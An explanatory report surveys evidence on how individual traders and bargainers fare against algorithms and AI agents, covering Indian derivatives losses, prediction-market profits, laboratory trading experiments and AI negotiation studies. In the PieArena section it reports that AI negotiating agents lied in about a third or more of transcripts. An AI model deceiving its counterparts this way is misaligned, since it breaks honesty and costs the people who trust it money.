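Futures on American share indexes trade without wholesalers, so small orders meet professional ones in the same order book. A study of one such contract, co-written by Andrei Kirilenko, then chief economist of the US futures regulator, followed 65 high-frequency firms in October 2010. The firms made $23 million that month at other traders' expense, according to IR Impact's *Retail investors lose most in trade with high-frequency traders, study shows* (2012). Most of the money came from larger short-term traders, but small traders had the highest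 short-term losses per contract. One month is thin evidence, but the result is what one would expect where nothing keeps small orders away from the fastest firms.

### Individual traders in India

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the market regulator, has published the results of millions of people who trade derivatives, mostly options on a share index. An option that pays out only if the index finishes above a certain level might cost ₹100 in the morning and be worth ₹300, or nothing, by the afternoon. In the year to March 2026, 59% of trading in index options was on the day the options expired.

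SEBI (2024) found that 93% of individual traders lost money over the three years to March 2024, and that together they lost more than ₹1.8 trillion (about $20 billion). Business Standard reported that in the last of those years, algorithms made 97% of the trading profits of foreign investment funds and 96% of those of proprietary firms, which trade with their own money. SEBI published another study in July 2025 and has since revised its figures for the year to March 2025, in which 90.9% of individuals lost money.

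Patankar and Rath (2026) found in *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)* that 87.7% of individual traders lost money in the year to March 2026. The average individual lost ₹117,000, or about $1,300. About three-quarters of the traders reported incomes below ₹500,000 a year, so a loss of that size would be a large part of a year's income for many of them. The number of active traders had fallen by about a fifth, mostly because people who traded very little dropped out, so the lower share of losers doesn't necessarily mean that traders improved.

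Funds and firms that used algorithms earned 99% of the profits in the two professional groups. That share is hard to interpret because SEBI counts a firm as algorithmic if it placed even one order by algorithm during the year. The firms that use algorithms also tend to be the biggest. Ten proprietary firms earned about three-quarters of all proprietary profits, and their capital and experienced staff would have given them an advantage over someone trading on a phone even if they had traded by hand. However, more than half of the 693 proprietary firms used no algorithms, and together they earned only about 1% of the group's profits, which suggests that professionals without algorithms also struggle in this market.

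Some individuals also used algorithms, but they don't appear to have benefited. SEBI's records flag 15% of individual traders as algorithmic in the latest year. Over two years, flagged traders accounted for about 30% of individuals' losses before costs, so on average each lost roughly two and a half times as much as an unflagged trader. But the flag also covers people whose brokers automatically closed their positions at the end of the day. These are often heavy day traders who never chose to use an algorithm, so the figures can't show that algorithms made individuals' results worse. They do give a reason to doubt that a small trader can fix the problem just by automating.

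### Losing to algorithms and trading too much

Before costs, derivatives trading only moves money between traders, so when individuals lose, other traders gain. In India, the winners are mostly firms with algorithms. But individuals might have lost to human professionals too, or they might be losing mainly because they trade too often and pay a fee each time.

Fees and taxes account for a minority of the Indian losses. The average individual lost ₹117,000, of which about ₹32,000 went on brokerage, exchange charges and taxes, and the remaining ₹85,000 went to other traders. Without any costs, 82.1% of individuals would have lost money, compared with the 87.7% who did.

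Frequent trading also multiplies any disadvantage a trader has on each trade. If someone bets ₹100 at a time on a coin that comes up in their favor 49% of the time, they are behind 51% of the time after one toss and nearly three-quarters of the time after 1,000. A better opponent lowers the trader's odds on each toss, and the trader chooses how many tosses to make. The loss therefore can't be divided cleanly between algorithms and overtrading, because each makes the other more expensive.

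The Indian records are consistent with this. Over two years, 86% of people who traded between ₹10,000 and ₹100,000 of options lost money, compared with 95% of those who traded more than ₹100 million. The 20% of traders with the highest turnover suffered 82% of the losses. People who had traded in earlier years were as likely to lose money as newcomers, and lost more than twice as much on average.

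In Patankar and Rath's table, the heaviest traders traded about 58 times as much as the middle group and lost about 12 times as much per person. These figures don't support Patankar and Rath's statement that increased trading led to disproportionately larger losses. The comparison is rough because turnover counts futures at the full value of the underlying shares, which inflates the totals of people who trade futures. It still suggests that heavy traders lose more because they trade more, not because they do worse on each trade.

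Individuals' results also depend on what they trade. In futures, they mostly made money in quarters when the index rose strongly and lost it when the index fell. In options, they lost in almost every quarter, whichever way the index went. Proprietary firms made ₹434 billion from options in the latest year and only ₹11 billion from futures. Fast computers alone probably don't explain individuals' losses, because they should have made futures much more profitable for those firms too. A likelier explanation is that the same algorithms have a bigger advantage in options, because an option about to expire is hard for a person to value and easy for a program.

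Evidence from before algorithms dominated trading supports the view that many people would lose money even without algorithms to trade against. Patankar and Rath cite a 2003 study by Jordan and Diltz in which about 67% of American day traders lost money. In *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (2009), Barber, Lee, Liu and Odean examined every investor's trades in Taiwanese shares from 1995 to 1999. Trading cost individuals 3.8 percentage points of return a year, about two-thirds of it in commissions and taxes, while institutions gained. Nearly all of the individuals' losses came from aggressive orders, which accept a price somebody else has offered.

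More recent studies found that a higher share of traders lost money, but they cover different people and products. In Brazil, 97% of people who day traded index futures for more than 300 days lost money. That figure excludes everyone who quit sooner, so comparing it with the American 67% doesn't show how algorithms affected traders' losses in the intervening years.

About 4.6 million Indians who traded derivatives in the year to March 2025 didn't trade them the year after. Some must have left because of their losses, which may amount to crowding out, and others probably left because SEBI tightened its rules. Either way, most of them are probably better off for leaving, since nearly nine in ten people in that market lose money.

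### Who profits on Polymarket and Kalshi

Prediction markets sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents implies a chance of about 30%. The two best known are Polymarket and Kalshi. Polymarket keeps its records on a public blockchain, which lets anyone calculate how much each account, or wallet, has won or lost.

Akey, Grégoire and colleagues found in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* that the top 1% of winning users took 76.5% of the profits across 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion. Three of the researchers reported in *Predictably Unprofitable* (Investments & Wealth Review, 2026) that about 40% of users were ahead. By comparison, 12% of Indian derivatives traders made money. In a survey reported in Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026), however, nearly eight in ten prediction market users said they had lost money.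 Both results may be accurate, because the survey covered prediction markets in general and relied on people's memories.

Winnings were even more concentrated in bets on the November 2026 US midterms. The top 1% of Polymarket accounts took 91% of the profits, roughly $23 million, and more than half of accounts lost money, according to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*.

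Concentrated winnings don't prove that the winners were programs, since a handful of rich people who bet heavily and got lucky would produce the same pattern. The most direct evidence on automation comes from a Bloomberg News analysis of every wallet active since the start of 2025, which The Edge Singapore published in April 2026. A tiny group of accounts that looked automated took most of the winners' profits, and everyone else together lost $131 million. More than 100,000 accounts lost at least $1,000, almost twice as many as gained that much. Like the researchers who studied Prosper, Bloomberg had to infer automation from how accounts traded.

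Another study, from London Business School and Yale, tried to separate skill from luck. Stephanie reports in *Polymarket's "smart money" is just 3% of users, study finds* that it classed 3.14% of 1.72 million accounts as skilled winners. The study found that these accounts and the market makers, who post offers to both buy and sell, took just over 30% of the gains. Up to 70% therefore went to accounts in neither group, some of which were presumably lucky. Akey and colleagues found that an account's results in one month only modestly predicted its results in the next, and they warn that even this link may reflect which accounts stayed active.

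All these figures count each wallet as one person. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that one person may use several wallets, and several people may share one. If one firm runs 50 successful wallets, profits are more concentrated than the published figures show.

#### How the automated accounts make money

One method is arbitrage, which means buying contracts whose combined price is wrong. If a contract on "yes" costs 55 cents and the matching contract on "no" costs 42 cents, buying both costs 97 cents and guarantees $1. Such mismatches vanish as soon as somebody exploits them. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) explains that finding them on Polymarket takes fast trading across many related markets. DL News reported that the three most successful wallets in that study made $4.2 million on about 10,200 bets in a year, or roughly $410 a bet, and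 that programs normally do this kind of trading.

Programs can also react to other people's bets. *Classifying Insider Trading Risk*, by the research group Anti-Corruption Data Collective (ACDC), examines bets on unlikely events around major military operations. Accounts that made a few well-aimed bets moved first, and very large accounts and partly automated ones followed. The early accounts earned the highest returns, but the followers made most of the profits. ACDC suspects that the followers were watching the public ledger for signs of inside information. Small bettors who sold to either group were trading against people or programs with more information.

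Most of the steady income probably comes from a slower business, posting offers for others to accept. Akey and colleagues found that successful traders on Polymarket mostly use limit orders, while unsuccessful ones accept other people's offers, much as individuals did in Taiwan in the 1990s. The top 1% of accounts that post offers handled 84.1% of the volume on that side of the market, according to *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026). Kalshi recruits trading firms and hedge funds to post offers, as Davis-Diver (2026) reports in *The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi*.

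Firms that post offers on Kalshi can make money from ordinary bettors without being fast. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, used 41.6 million trades to show that bettors buy too many "yes" contracts in markets that mostly end in "no". Suppose bettors pay 12 cents for contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and the event happens 10% of the time. They lose two cents a contract on average, and the sellers earn those two cents by waiting for the outcome. The firms lose money to better-informed traders, particularly in markets on a single name, but they earn enough from ordinary bettors to cover those losses. They make twice as much per contract in single-name markets as in broader ones.

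Part of what small bettors lose on Kalshi comes from overpaying for unlikely events. A human bookmaker would have profited from the same mistake, so they would keep losing that money without algorithms. Algorithms might reduce the loss if enough of them competed to sell those contracts at lower prices. That competition may be weak, at least on Polymarket, because a few accounts make most of the offers.

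### Small investors with AI agents of their own

ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) reports a surge in AI trading bots on Polymarket that use news and market signals to forecast events. Some of their owners are probably small investors. But the public ledger doesn't show whether a trade came from a hedge fund's program or a small investor's AI agent, and none of these studies compares small investors who use AI agents with similar ones who don't.

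The nearest substitute is *Prediction Arena* (2026), which tested the AI models themselves by giving them real money to trade with from February 9 to March 9, 2026. The models lost 22.6% on average on Kalshi and 1.1% on Polymarket.

The models may have lost less on Polymarket because they could choose any market on the exchange and so avoid bad bets, or because the month's events happened to suit them. The test lasted four weeks, covered few models, and had no group of people betting under the same conditions, so it can't show whether an owner would have done better alone. AI companies have also released much stronger models since March. Still, the results show that in early 2026 a person couldn't count on making money by handing an account to a leading AI model.

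An agent might also change how much its owner trades. An agent that judges no better than its owner but trades day and night would make many more trades at unfavorable odds, and its owner would very likely lose more. An owner could instead tell the agent to trade rarely and to avoid options on the day they expire. Those instructions require no forecasting skill, and judging by the Indian figures, they would probably save many people more money than better predictions would.

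## Experiments in which people trade or bargain against programs

Trading records show who won and who lost, but not how the losers would have done without the programs. In a laboratory, researchers know which traders are programs, and they can run the same market twice, once with people only and once with programs replacing some of them. They can also decide what the goods are worth. If they promise to pay a buyer $10 for one unit and she buys it for $7, she has gained exactly $3.

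*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) applies the same method to bargaining. People exchange offers in real time with either another person or an agent built on a GPT model. The game is otherwise the same, so any difference in results beyond chance comes from the opponent.

### The IBM experiment

*Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction* (Das, Hanson, Kephart and Tesauro, 2001) reports the first laboratory experiment in which people and programs traded with each other. The four IBM researchers had six people and six programs buy and sell through a continuous order book. Each person had a counterpart program with the same role and the same values for the goods.

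There were two kinds of program, both simple. One set its prices using a profit margin, which it adjusted as offers succeeded or failed. As a seller with a cost of $2.00, it might ask 10% more, or $2.20. The other used recent offers to estimate how likely someone was to accept each possible price, and chose the price with the highest expected profit.

The programs did better than the people in all six sessions. *Studies of interactions between human traders and algorithmic trading systems*, a review for the British government, compares each group's earnings with what it would have made if every trade had happened at the price that balances supply and demand. People earned 87.6% of that amount and programs earned 102.6%.

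Most of what the people lost did not go to the programs. Assuming both groups could have earned the same amount, the people fell short by 12.4 points while the programs gained only 2.6. The rest was lost because some worthwhile trades never happened or the goods went to buyers who valued them less. This surprised Das and colleagues because traders in earlier markets with only people or only programs had captured nearly all the possible gains.

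### How much of the gap was speed

Das and colleagues slowed their programs down so that people had a chance to trade with them. The fast programs paused for about a second and resumed early whenever anyone made an offer or a trade. The slow ones paused for about five seconds and resumed early only after a trade.

Only one of the six sessions used slow programs. The slow programs also beat the people, so speed probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but one session is too little to say how much it does explain. The slow programs also reacted to less information, because they ignored offers that nobody accepted, so more sessions of the same kind would not have separated the effect of speed from the effect of information.

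Later experiments don't show a steady advantage from being faster. *Algorithmic trading in experimental markets with human traders* (Bao, Nekrasova and colleagues, 2022) surveys this literature. In a 2013 experiment, programs' lead over people seemed smaller when the programs paused for one second than when they paused for five, but it was large again at a tenth of a second. In a 2007 experiment, patient programs earned more than impatient ones, because impatient buyers kept raising their offers and pushed the price up. People earned the least overall, but the gap came from human sellers. Human buyers did about as well as the programs that were buying.

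### What later experiments confirmed

Nobody repeated the IBM experiment for ten years, until De Luca and Cliff did so in 2011 and the programs won again. In a second paper that year, *Human-Agent Auction Interactions*, they reported that a newer program did even better against people. The confirmation came from researchers close to the subject, since Cliff had designed the profit-margin program that IBM used and both men helped write the British review.

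A much larger test supported IBM's result only in part. In *Speed traps*, Peng, Shachat and colleagues (2023) recruited 746 students in Wuhan, China, and ran the profit-margin program at both of IBM's speeds. In markets with three people and three fast programs on each side, program buyers earned about 210 points a round and human buyers about 175, while human sellers earned 170 points and program sellers 141. Overall, people took 49% of the possible gains and programs 50%. Slow programs did slightly worse than people.

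Human buyers also caught up. The researchers estimate that the buyers' shortfall shrank by about nine points a round, from nearly 60 in the first round to roughly zero in the eighth and last. Traders in these markets also captured almost all the possible gains, so mixing people and programs does not inevitably cause the waste seen in IBM's sessions.

The fast programs did badly when they made up one whole side of the market. Human buyers facing six fast program sellers took 84% of the gains, compared with 50% when the sellers were people. Human sellers facing fast program buyers took 79%, up from 49%. The programs conceded too quickly. Suppose a program can sell profitably at any price above $2 and asks for $3. If nobody accepts, it cuts its price, and it may cut it again a second later. A buyer can end up paying little more than $2 just by being slow to type.

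This result shows that a fast program needs to be good at waiting. It is a poor guide to the programs that stay in use in real markets, because a company losing money like this would slow its program down or switch it off.

### Who keeps the gains

In *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare*, Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth (2023) replaced some human traders with programs that posted offers for others to accept. The total gains from trade rose, but the increase went to the programs. This seems to conflict with the Canadian evidence that small investors paid more, or at least no less, when automated dealers reduced their activity. Competition between dealers in real markets may explain the difference.

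In another experiment that Bao and colleagues describe, two closely related assets traded in separate markets, and a program bought whichever was too cheap and sold the other. The program profited from trading with people, but people's total earnings were not significantly lower than in markets without it. A slower version made only a fraction of the profit but corrected prices about as well, so the extra speed did almost nothing for other traders.

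People's results also depended on the person and the conditions. In a 2010 experiment, people generally earned less than programs but sometimes did better during crashes. In a 2018 experiment, each person traded alone against a group of programs, and those with better working memory earned more, especially in the more complicated markets.

The survey includes one experiment that compared assisted and unassisted people directly. Participants could trade by hand or launch simple trading programs, and they used the programs in roughly 67% to 80% of trades. Those who used programs earned no more than those who traded by hand. The programs acted on a target price that the user chose, so if the user misjudged what the asset was worth, the program traded on that mistake faster.

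### People, language models and an optimising program

Bargaining gives a program more room to use judgement than an order book does. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026, first released in 2025), Qian, Zhu and colleagues had 216 Americans play a trading game in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour. Players took turns proposing swaps, three each, which the other two could accept or refuse. Players were paid according to their gains.

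The researchers then replayed the same games with programs in all three seats. They did this with two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with an optimising program written for this game. The optimising program kept track of the values the other players might have, crossed out those that didn't fit whenever someone accepted or refused a swap, and proposed the swap with the highest expected profit.

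In the three-colour version, groups of optimising programs achieved 80% of the largest possible gain, GPT-4o groups 62%, groups of people 59% and Gemini groups 42%. The gap between GPT-4o and people is too small to distinguish from chance.

Other players often refused the optimising program's offers, refused people's offers less often, and usually accepted the language models' offers. Refusals did the optimising program little harm, because it made about $3.17 on each accepted proposal, compared with $1.21 for people and $0.44 for GPT-4o. The program also used each refusal to narrow down what the other players wanted. GPT-4o got its offers accepted by giving away about 1.8 chips for each chip it received.

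People's typical successful offer was one chip for one chip, which Qian and colleagues interpret as fairness. But trading equal numbers of chips can produce unequal gains. Suppose Ann and Bob both value green chips at 50 cents, and Ann, who values blue chips at 90 cents, swaps five green chips for five of Bob's blue ones. She gains $2. Bob gains $1.50 if he values blue chips at 20 cents, but only 25 cents if he values them at 45 cents. One for one is also the easiest offer to think of, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge. When they asked players about their strategy, 112 answers mentioned making money and 56 mentioned cooperation. So the offers probably reflect fairness, convenience and an expectation that lopsided offers would fail.

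No group mixed people and programs, so the study can't show what happens to people who bargain with programs. The optimising program assumed that other players would accept any profitable swap, as its copies did. People might refuse a swap that looked greedy, so the program could do worse against them. GPT-4o's generosity would have benefited anyone bargaining with it.

### Business students against GPT-5

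GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models bargain differently. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 participants could ask for help from a newer model that was already better than people at a three-player bargaining game.

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is the best direct test of a newer model. At the end of a negotiation course at an American business school, MBA students negotiated by text with an agent built on GPT-5. The researchers measured how each deal divided the "pie", the gain over what the two sides would get by walking away. If a seller would walk away below $500,000 and a buyer above $600,000, the pie is $100,000, and a price of $540,000 gives the seller 40% of it.

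In the first exercise, students sold a property to the agent, and 92% of the 89 sessions ended in a deal. In the second, a take-home assignment, they negotiated several terms of a job offer, such as salary and start date, just after a lesson on this kind of negotiation. About 92% of the 55 sessions ended in a deal. The agent did as well as the students or better in both exercises, which is a strong result because the students had far more training than most house sellers or job applicants.

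The property exercise is weaker evidence than the job exercise, in which Zhu and colleagues assigned roles at random. In the property exercise, students always sold and the agent always bought, and students did not play the same scenario against one another. Part of any gap between students and the agent could therefore come from the agent's role as buyer.

A capable opponent might also increase the total value that the two sides divide. In a separate job negotiation, 23 pairs of students achieved 87% of the maximum total value on average, while pairs of GPT-5 agents achieved 96%. A person who took 46% of the larger total would get slightly more than one who took half of the smaller. Nobody has shown that people get such a deal in practice, and it could arise only where there are several terms to trade off, because when price is the only issue, whatever the agent gains the person loses.

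Some of the advantage may come from lying. Zhu and colleagues had negotiation transcripts scored for deception and found lie rates of about 34% for GPT-5.2 and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, but much lower rates for models from xAI. People could lose money by believing a model that lies about its other offers.

### When people know that a program is there

Traders sometimes behave differently once they know about a program. Jens Grossklags and Carsten Schmidt tested this with a program that exploited mismatched prices. They ran six sessions with people alone, six with the program kept secret, and six with it announced. Compared with people alone, the market priced assets less accurately when the program was secret and more accurately when it was announced, apparently because traders who knew about it became more cautious and bid closer to what the assets were worth.

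Other experiments that Bao and colleagues review had conflicting results. In one, researchers told people that a program might be present when there was none, and prices still moved closer to the assets' true value. In another, prices moved further away. Participants there also waited longer before placing their first orders, which suggests wariness. Whether the researchers described the program as taking advantage of people or as making trading easier made little difference. In a third experiment, an announcement that gave no details of the program's strategy had no effect.

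Knowing that the other party is a program matters more in bargaining, where people can refuse a deal out of anger or distrust. In *For What It's Worth*, Erlei, Das and colleagues (2022) found that people gave up money to avoid bargaining with AI systems. If customers do the same in real markets, some will be crowded out even where the agents would have offered fair terms.

People can also be more willing to accept low offers from programs. TechRound reports an experiment in which 49.2% of participants accepted an offer of ten cents from a supposed AI, while 37.5% accepted the same offer from a person. A low offer may feel less insulting when it comes from a program. This willingness would weaken people's bargaining position, since the risk of refusal is the main deterrent to low offers. If the two sides were splitting $1, an AI that kept 90 cents would expect to earn about 44 cents, against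 34 cents for a person making the same offer. Both would still earn more by offering an even split, which nearly everyone accepts.

The difference may shrink when people remember that someone receives the algorithm's earnings. In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues found that people mostly treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, but were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person. That case is more realistic, because an AI agent in a shop or a housing market always acts for someone who keeps the gains.

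### Small stakes, short sessions and students

Participants in the Wuhan experiment earned about $12 on average, and players in the chip game earned $12.24. Refusing ten cents to make a point costs far less than refusing a job offer that is $1,000 too low. When the stakes are high, people may resist unfair offers from programs less, but they may also prepare more carefully or hire help, so the laboratory results could be wrong in either direction.

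The Wuhan students traded for only 20 minutes, and human buyers were just catching up when the experiment ended. With more time, they might have moved ahead, or they might have tired while the programs did not. Short sessions between strangers also don't show whether an agent that bargains hard loses customers over time.

University students probably do better against programs than the general public would. If working memory helps people compete with programs, experiments on students understate what others would lose. The business students in *PieArena* were probably among the strongest opponents, although course credit and a prize lottery gave them less reason to bargain hard than someone selling their own home.

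The most important difference between these experiments and a real market is that participants know exactly what each unit is worth to them. This makes the results precise, but it also means that nobody can win by judging value better, as a program might by spotting a good loan that others have missed, or a person might by noticing a sunny yard that is missing from a house's records. The experiments mostly test speed, patience and bargaining skill.

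## Experiments in which AI agents act for people

If people lose to programs because they have none of their own, the obvious remedy is to give them one. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) are hopeful in *The Coasean Singularity* that AI agents could help people bargain with professionals. Most families buy a house about once a decade, while professionals sell houses every day. An agent that draws on millions of past sales could give every family the bargaining power of someone who buys all the time.

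Experiments in which every participant had an agent give this idea limited support. The agents could find goods, haggle and close deals, but some agents bargained better than others, and some people gave their agents better instructions.

### Colleagues selling their belongings

The most realistic of these experiments is *Project Deal* (2026) by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco to spend a week trading belongings such as a snowboard and a folding bike. Each employee had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The researchers turned each person's answers into instructions for their agent. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without consulting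 their owners again. The system ran the agents in random order, so none could win by answering faster.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, with the same people and goods. In two copies, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Opus or on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods. They did not know until the end which market was real or that some agents were weaker.

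People did better with Opus than with Haiku. In the mixed markets, a person with Opus completed about two more deals, which is a large difference because the average employee took part in only about five deals in the real market, counting both purchases and sales. Opus also sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. Someone who bought three things and sold three would have ended up about $15 worse off with Haiku, in a market where the median price was $12.

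Some individual cases were much more lopsided. An Opus agent sold a folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. For a lab-grown ruby, Opus asked $60 and several buyers pushed the price up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 and came down to $35.

In the ruby example, part of the difference seems to come from the opening price. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) tested GPT and Gemini models and found that a higher opening price from the seller generally led to a higher final price. Buyers paid less when they made the first offer. Smaller models also sometimes went back on concessions they had made, which left the other side unsure how much they were willing to pay.

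If the two price effects Anthropic found simply add up, they nearly cancel when both sides use the stronger agent. The seller's Opus adds $2.68 and the buyer's Opus takes off $2.45, so the price ends up 23 cents above what two Haiku agents would agree on. A better agent would then get its owner better prices only while other people have worse agents. An employee who kept Haiku while everyone else moved to Opus would lose about $2.50 on every deal, so each person has a reason to pay for the upgrade even though the group gains little from it.

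The group might still gain if better agents found deals that would otherwise not have happened, but there is no clear sign of this. The four markets produced 782 deals, or about 196 each, and the real market, where everyone had Opus, produced 186. The other all-Opus market may have done better, but some of the extra deals that Opus users made in the mixed markets were probably ones that Haiku users missed.

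Anthropic assigned the models at random, so the gap between them is unlikely to reflect differences between the employees. The exact prices are less certain because they come only from completed deals, and Opus may have picked better opportunities. Anthropic also charges more for Opus than for Haiku, so it has an interest in showing that Opus is worth the money.

The experiment is a poor guide to the size of the gap elsewhere. The participants were volunteers from an AI company, selling things they wanted to get rid of to people they would see at work the next day. One asked his agent to be nice because he didn't want colleagues to think of him as a haggler. Nobody traded by hand, so the experiment shows how much worse people did with a weaker agent than with a better one, but not whether a person with Haiku did better than a person with no agent.

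### Skill at giving instructions

Some employees wanted a tougher agent, including one who said it should "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Sellers who gave such instructions got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had set asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After allowing for that, the gain was about $1, too little to distinguish from chance. Buyers who asked for hard bargaining paid 56 cents more than others, which could also be due to chance. Anthropic concluded that the quality of the model mattered much more than the instructions.

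The evidence on buyers is too weak to support that conclusion. The margin of error around the 56 cents is about $4 either way, so hard bargaining could have saved buyers $3 an item, more than they saved by having Opus instead of Haiku. The employees also chose their own instructions, and those who asked for a tough agent may have differed from the rest in other ways.

*Agentic Interactions* (2026), by Imas, Lee and Misra, found that the instructions people gave their agents mattered a great deal. Participants' agents negotiated the price of a 2020 Toyota Camry. Each participant wrote one set of instructions for buying and another for selling, and could test them as often as they liked before their agents negotiated with other participants' agents. A seller who failed to reach a deal would get $18,000 by trading the car in, and a buyer who failed would pay a dealer $22,000, so the two sides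 had $4,000 to divide. A participant who got half of the $4,000 in both roles earned a $2 bonus, and one who got more earned a larger bonus.

Everyone had the same goal and the same facts about the car, so the results could differ only because of the instructions or because a language model's answers vary. The wording of the instructions accounted for about 63% of the variation in results. The true share may be lower, because the researchers measured wording by turning each text into a long list of numbers, a method that can fit some of the variation by chance. The writers' characteristics, such as gender and personality, accounted for about 17%, even though the agents had no information about who had written their instructions.

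Results were at least as unequal as when people negotiated over the same car themselves. eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary of the study, reports that the variance in results was 16.5% higher with agents, so a typical result was only about 8% further from the average. It also reports that about 14% of deals between agents split the $4,000 evenly, compared with 35% of deals between people. eLLMo sells simulated customers and has an interest in showing that instructions matter, so its figures need more caution than the researchers' own.

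If the fall in even splits is real, agents remove a protection that weak bargainers now have. Many people settle on half because it seems fair, including some who could have pushed for more. A poor haggler selling the Camry to such a person gets $20,000. An agent told to get the lowest possible price has no reason to stop there unless its owner asks it to.

Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency". It does not seem to be the same skill as haggling, because gender and some other traits sometimes had the opposite effect from the one they had in negotiations between people. According to eLLMo, women did worse than men when they sold the car themselves, but their agents did better than men's agents. People who haggle badly may therefore gain from delegating, while others will lose an advantage they had or be bad at both haggling and instructing an agent.

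The two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic tested only whether people had asked for hard bargaining, while Imas and colleagues measured everything in the instructions. Anthropic's employees also answered an interviewer's questions instead of writing instructions from scratch, which may have evened out differences in skill. If so, an agent that interviews its user would narrow the gap between users more than one that relies on them to write good instructions.

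Imas and colleagues found that better models made little difference, which is another apparent contradiction. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that they used the same model for everyone and varied the people who wrote the instructions. Switching everyone to a better model gives nobody an advantage, which fits with Anthropic's two price effects cancelling out.

Instructions also mattered in a much larger contest. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited people around the world to write and refine instructions for AI negotiators, which then held more than 120,000 negotiations. According to MIT Sloan, MIT's business school, cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse, although many participants had assumed that a ruthless agent would do best. Anthropic's hard bargainers also had poor results. MIT Sloan (2026) expects the best results from agents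 that combine established principles of negotiation with techniques specific to AI models. Few ordinary buyers know such techniques, but a company that negotiates every day can hire someone who does.

### Shoppers' agents against shops' agents

Colleagues trading ping-pong balls are roughly equals, unlike a shopper who uses a small model on a phone to bargain with a large company's agent. *The Automated but Risky Game* simulated the shopper's case with nine models and real products, including electronics, cars and houses. Both agents knew the list price, the buyer's agent also had a budget, and only the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost. Buyers with weaker agents paid roughly 2% more.

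When both sides used DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest bargainers in the test, buyers got an average discount of 6.1%. When the buyer used the much older GPT-3.5 instead, the discount fell to 3.0%. When only the seller used a weak model, the discount rose to between 11% and 17%.

Sellers had more to lose from a bad agent than buyers did. Sellers with weak agents got prices 9.5% lower on average, and 14% lower in the worst case. The paper describes this as lost profit, but the percentages measure the sale price, so the loss of profit would be much larger. For example, if a shopkeeper buys something for $80 and a good agent would sell it for $94, a weak agent that gets 14% less would sell it for about $81, and the profit would fall from $14 to about $1. Someone selling a used car to a dealer with a better agent may need more protection than someone buying one from that dealer.

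In the simulation, a better agent helped buyers much less than sellers. Against a GPT-3.5 seller, the discounts that the best and worst buyers' agents obtained differed by only 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, the choice of seller's agent changed the discount by up to 14.9 points. In Project Deal, however, a better agent was worth about as much to buyers as to sellers. The imbalance in the simulation may come from its rules, which gave cost information only to sellers and always required buyers to make the first offer.

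Larger versions of Qwen2.5, a Chinese model tested in six sizes, also got better deals in both roles. All of the models in the study are now old. Its percentages for weak and strong agents rest on 39 negotiations with an average price of about $1.4 million, so houses affect them far more than phones do. Project Deal is better evidence that the gap persists in newer models, because it found one between two models that Anthropic had only recently released.

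### Taking the first offer

In all of these bargaining experiments, each agent had time to answer, but agents can also make speed matter more, even when buyers are in no hurry. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for up to 300 restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted particular dishes or services and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The agents searched, asked questions, received offers and paid.

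The customers' agents were good at finding information that listings left out. When the search showed them the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary search they did worse, but still better than a customer who didn't know about the extras and picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu. A person could get the same information by phoning every restaurant, but few people would do that for one meal.

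Every model strongly favored the first offer it received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Agents hardly ever accepted the third offer. Bansal and colleagues reported that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although the advantage was only 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1, the least affected model, chose contractors.

Taking the first offer harms a customer only if a later one would have been better. The evidence of such harm comes from a separate test in which the agents saw 100 search results instead of three. The customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it could probably have done better. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents with more results contact more unsuitable businesses, receive more poor offers early and accept one of them.

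This would hurt sellers who answer by hand. Suppose a restaurant owner reads her messages after the lunch rush and offers a plate for $9, but a rival's agent offered the same plate for $11 within seconds of the request and the customer's agent accepted. The customer pays $2 more than necessary, and the owner loses a sale that her lower price should have won. The simulation had no human sellers, so it didn't measure this effect, but the owner's position would be much like that of a small lender on Prosper in March 2013. If she bought a fast agent of her own, she would be drawn into a speed race.

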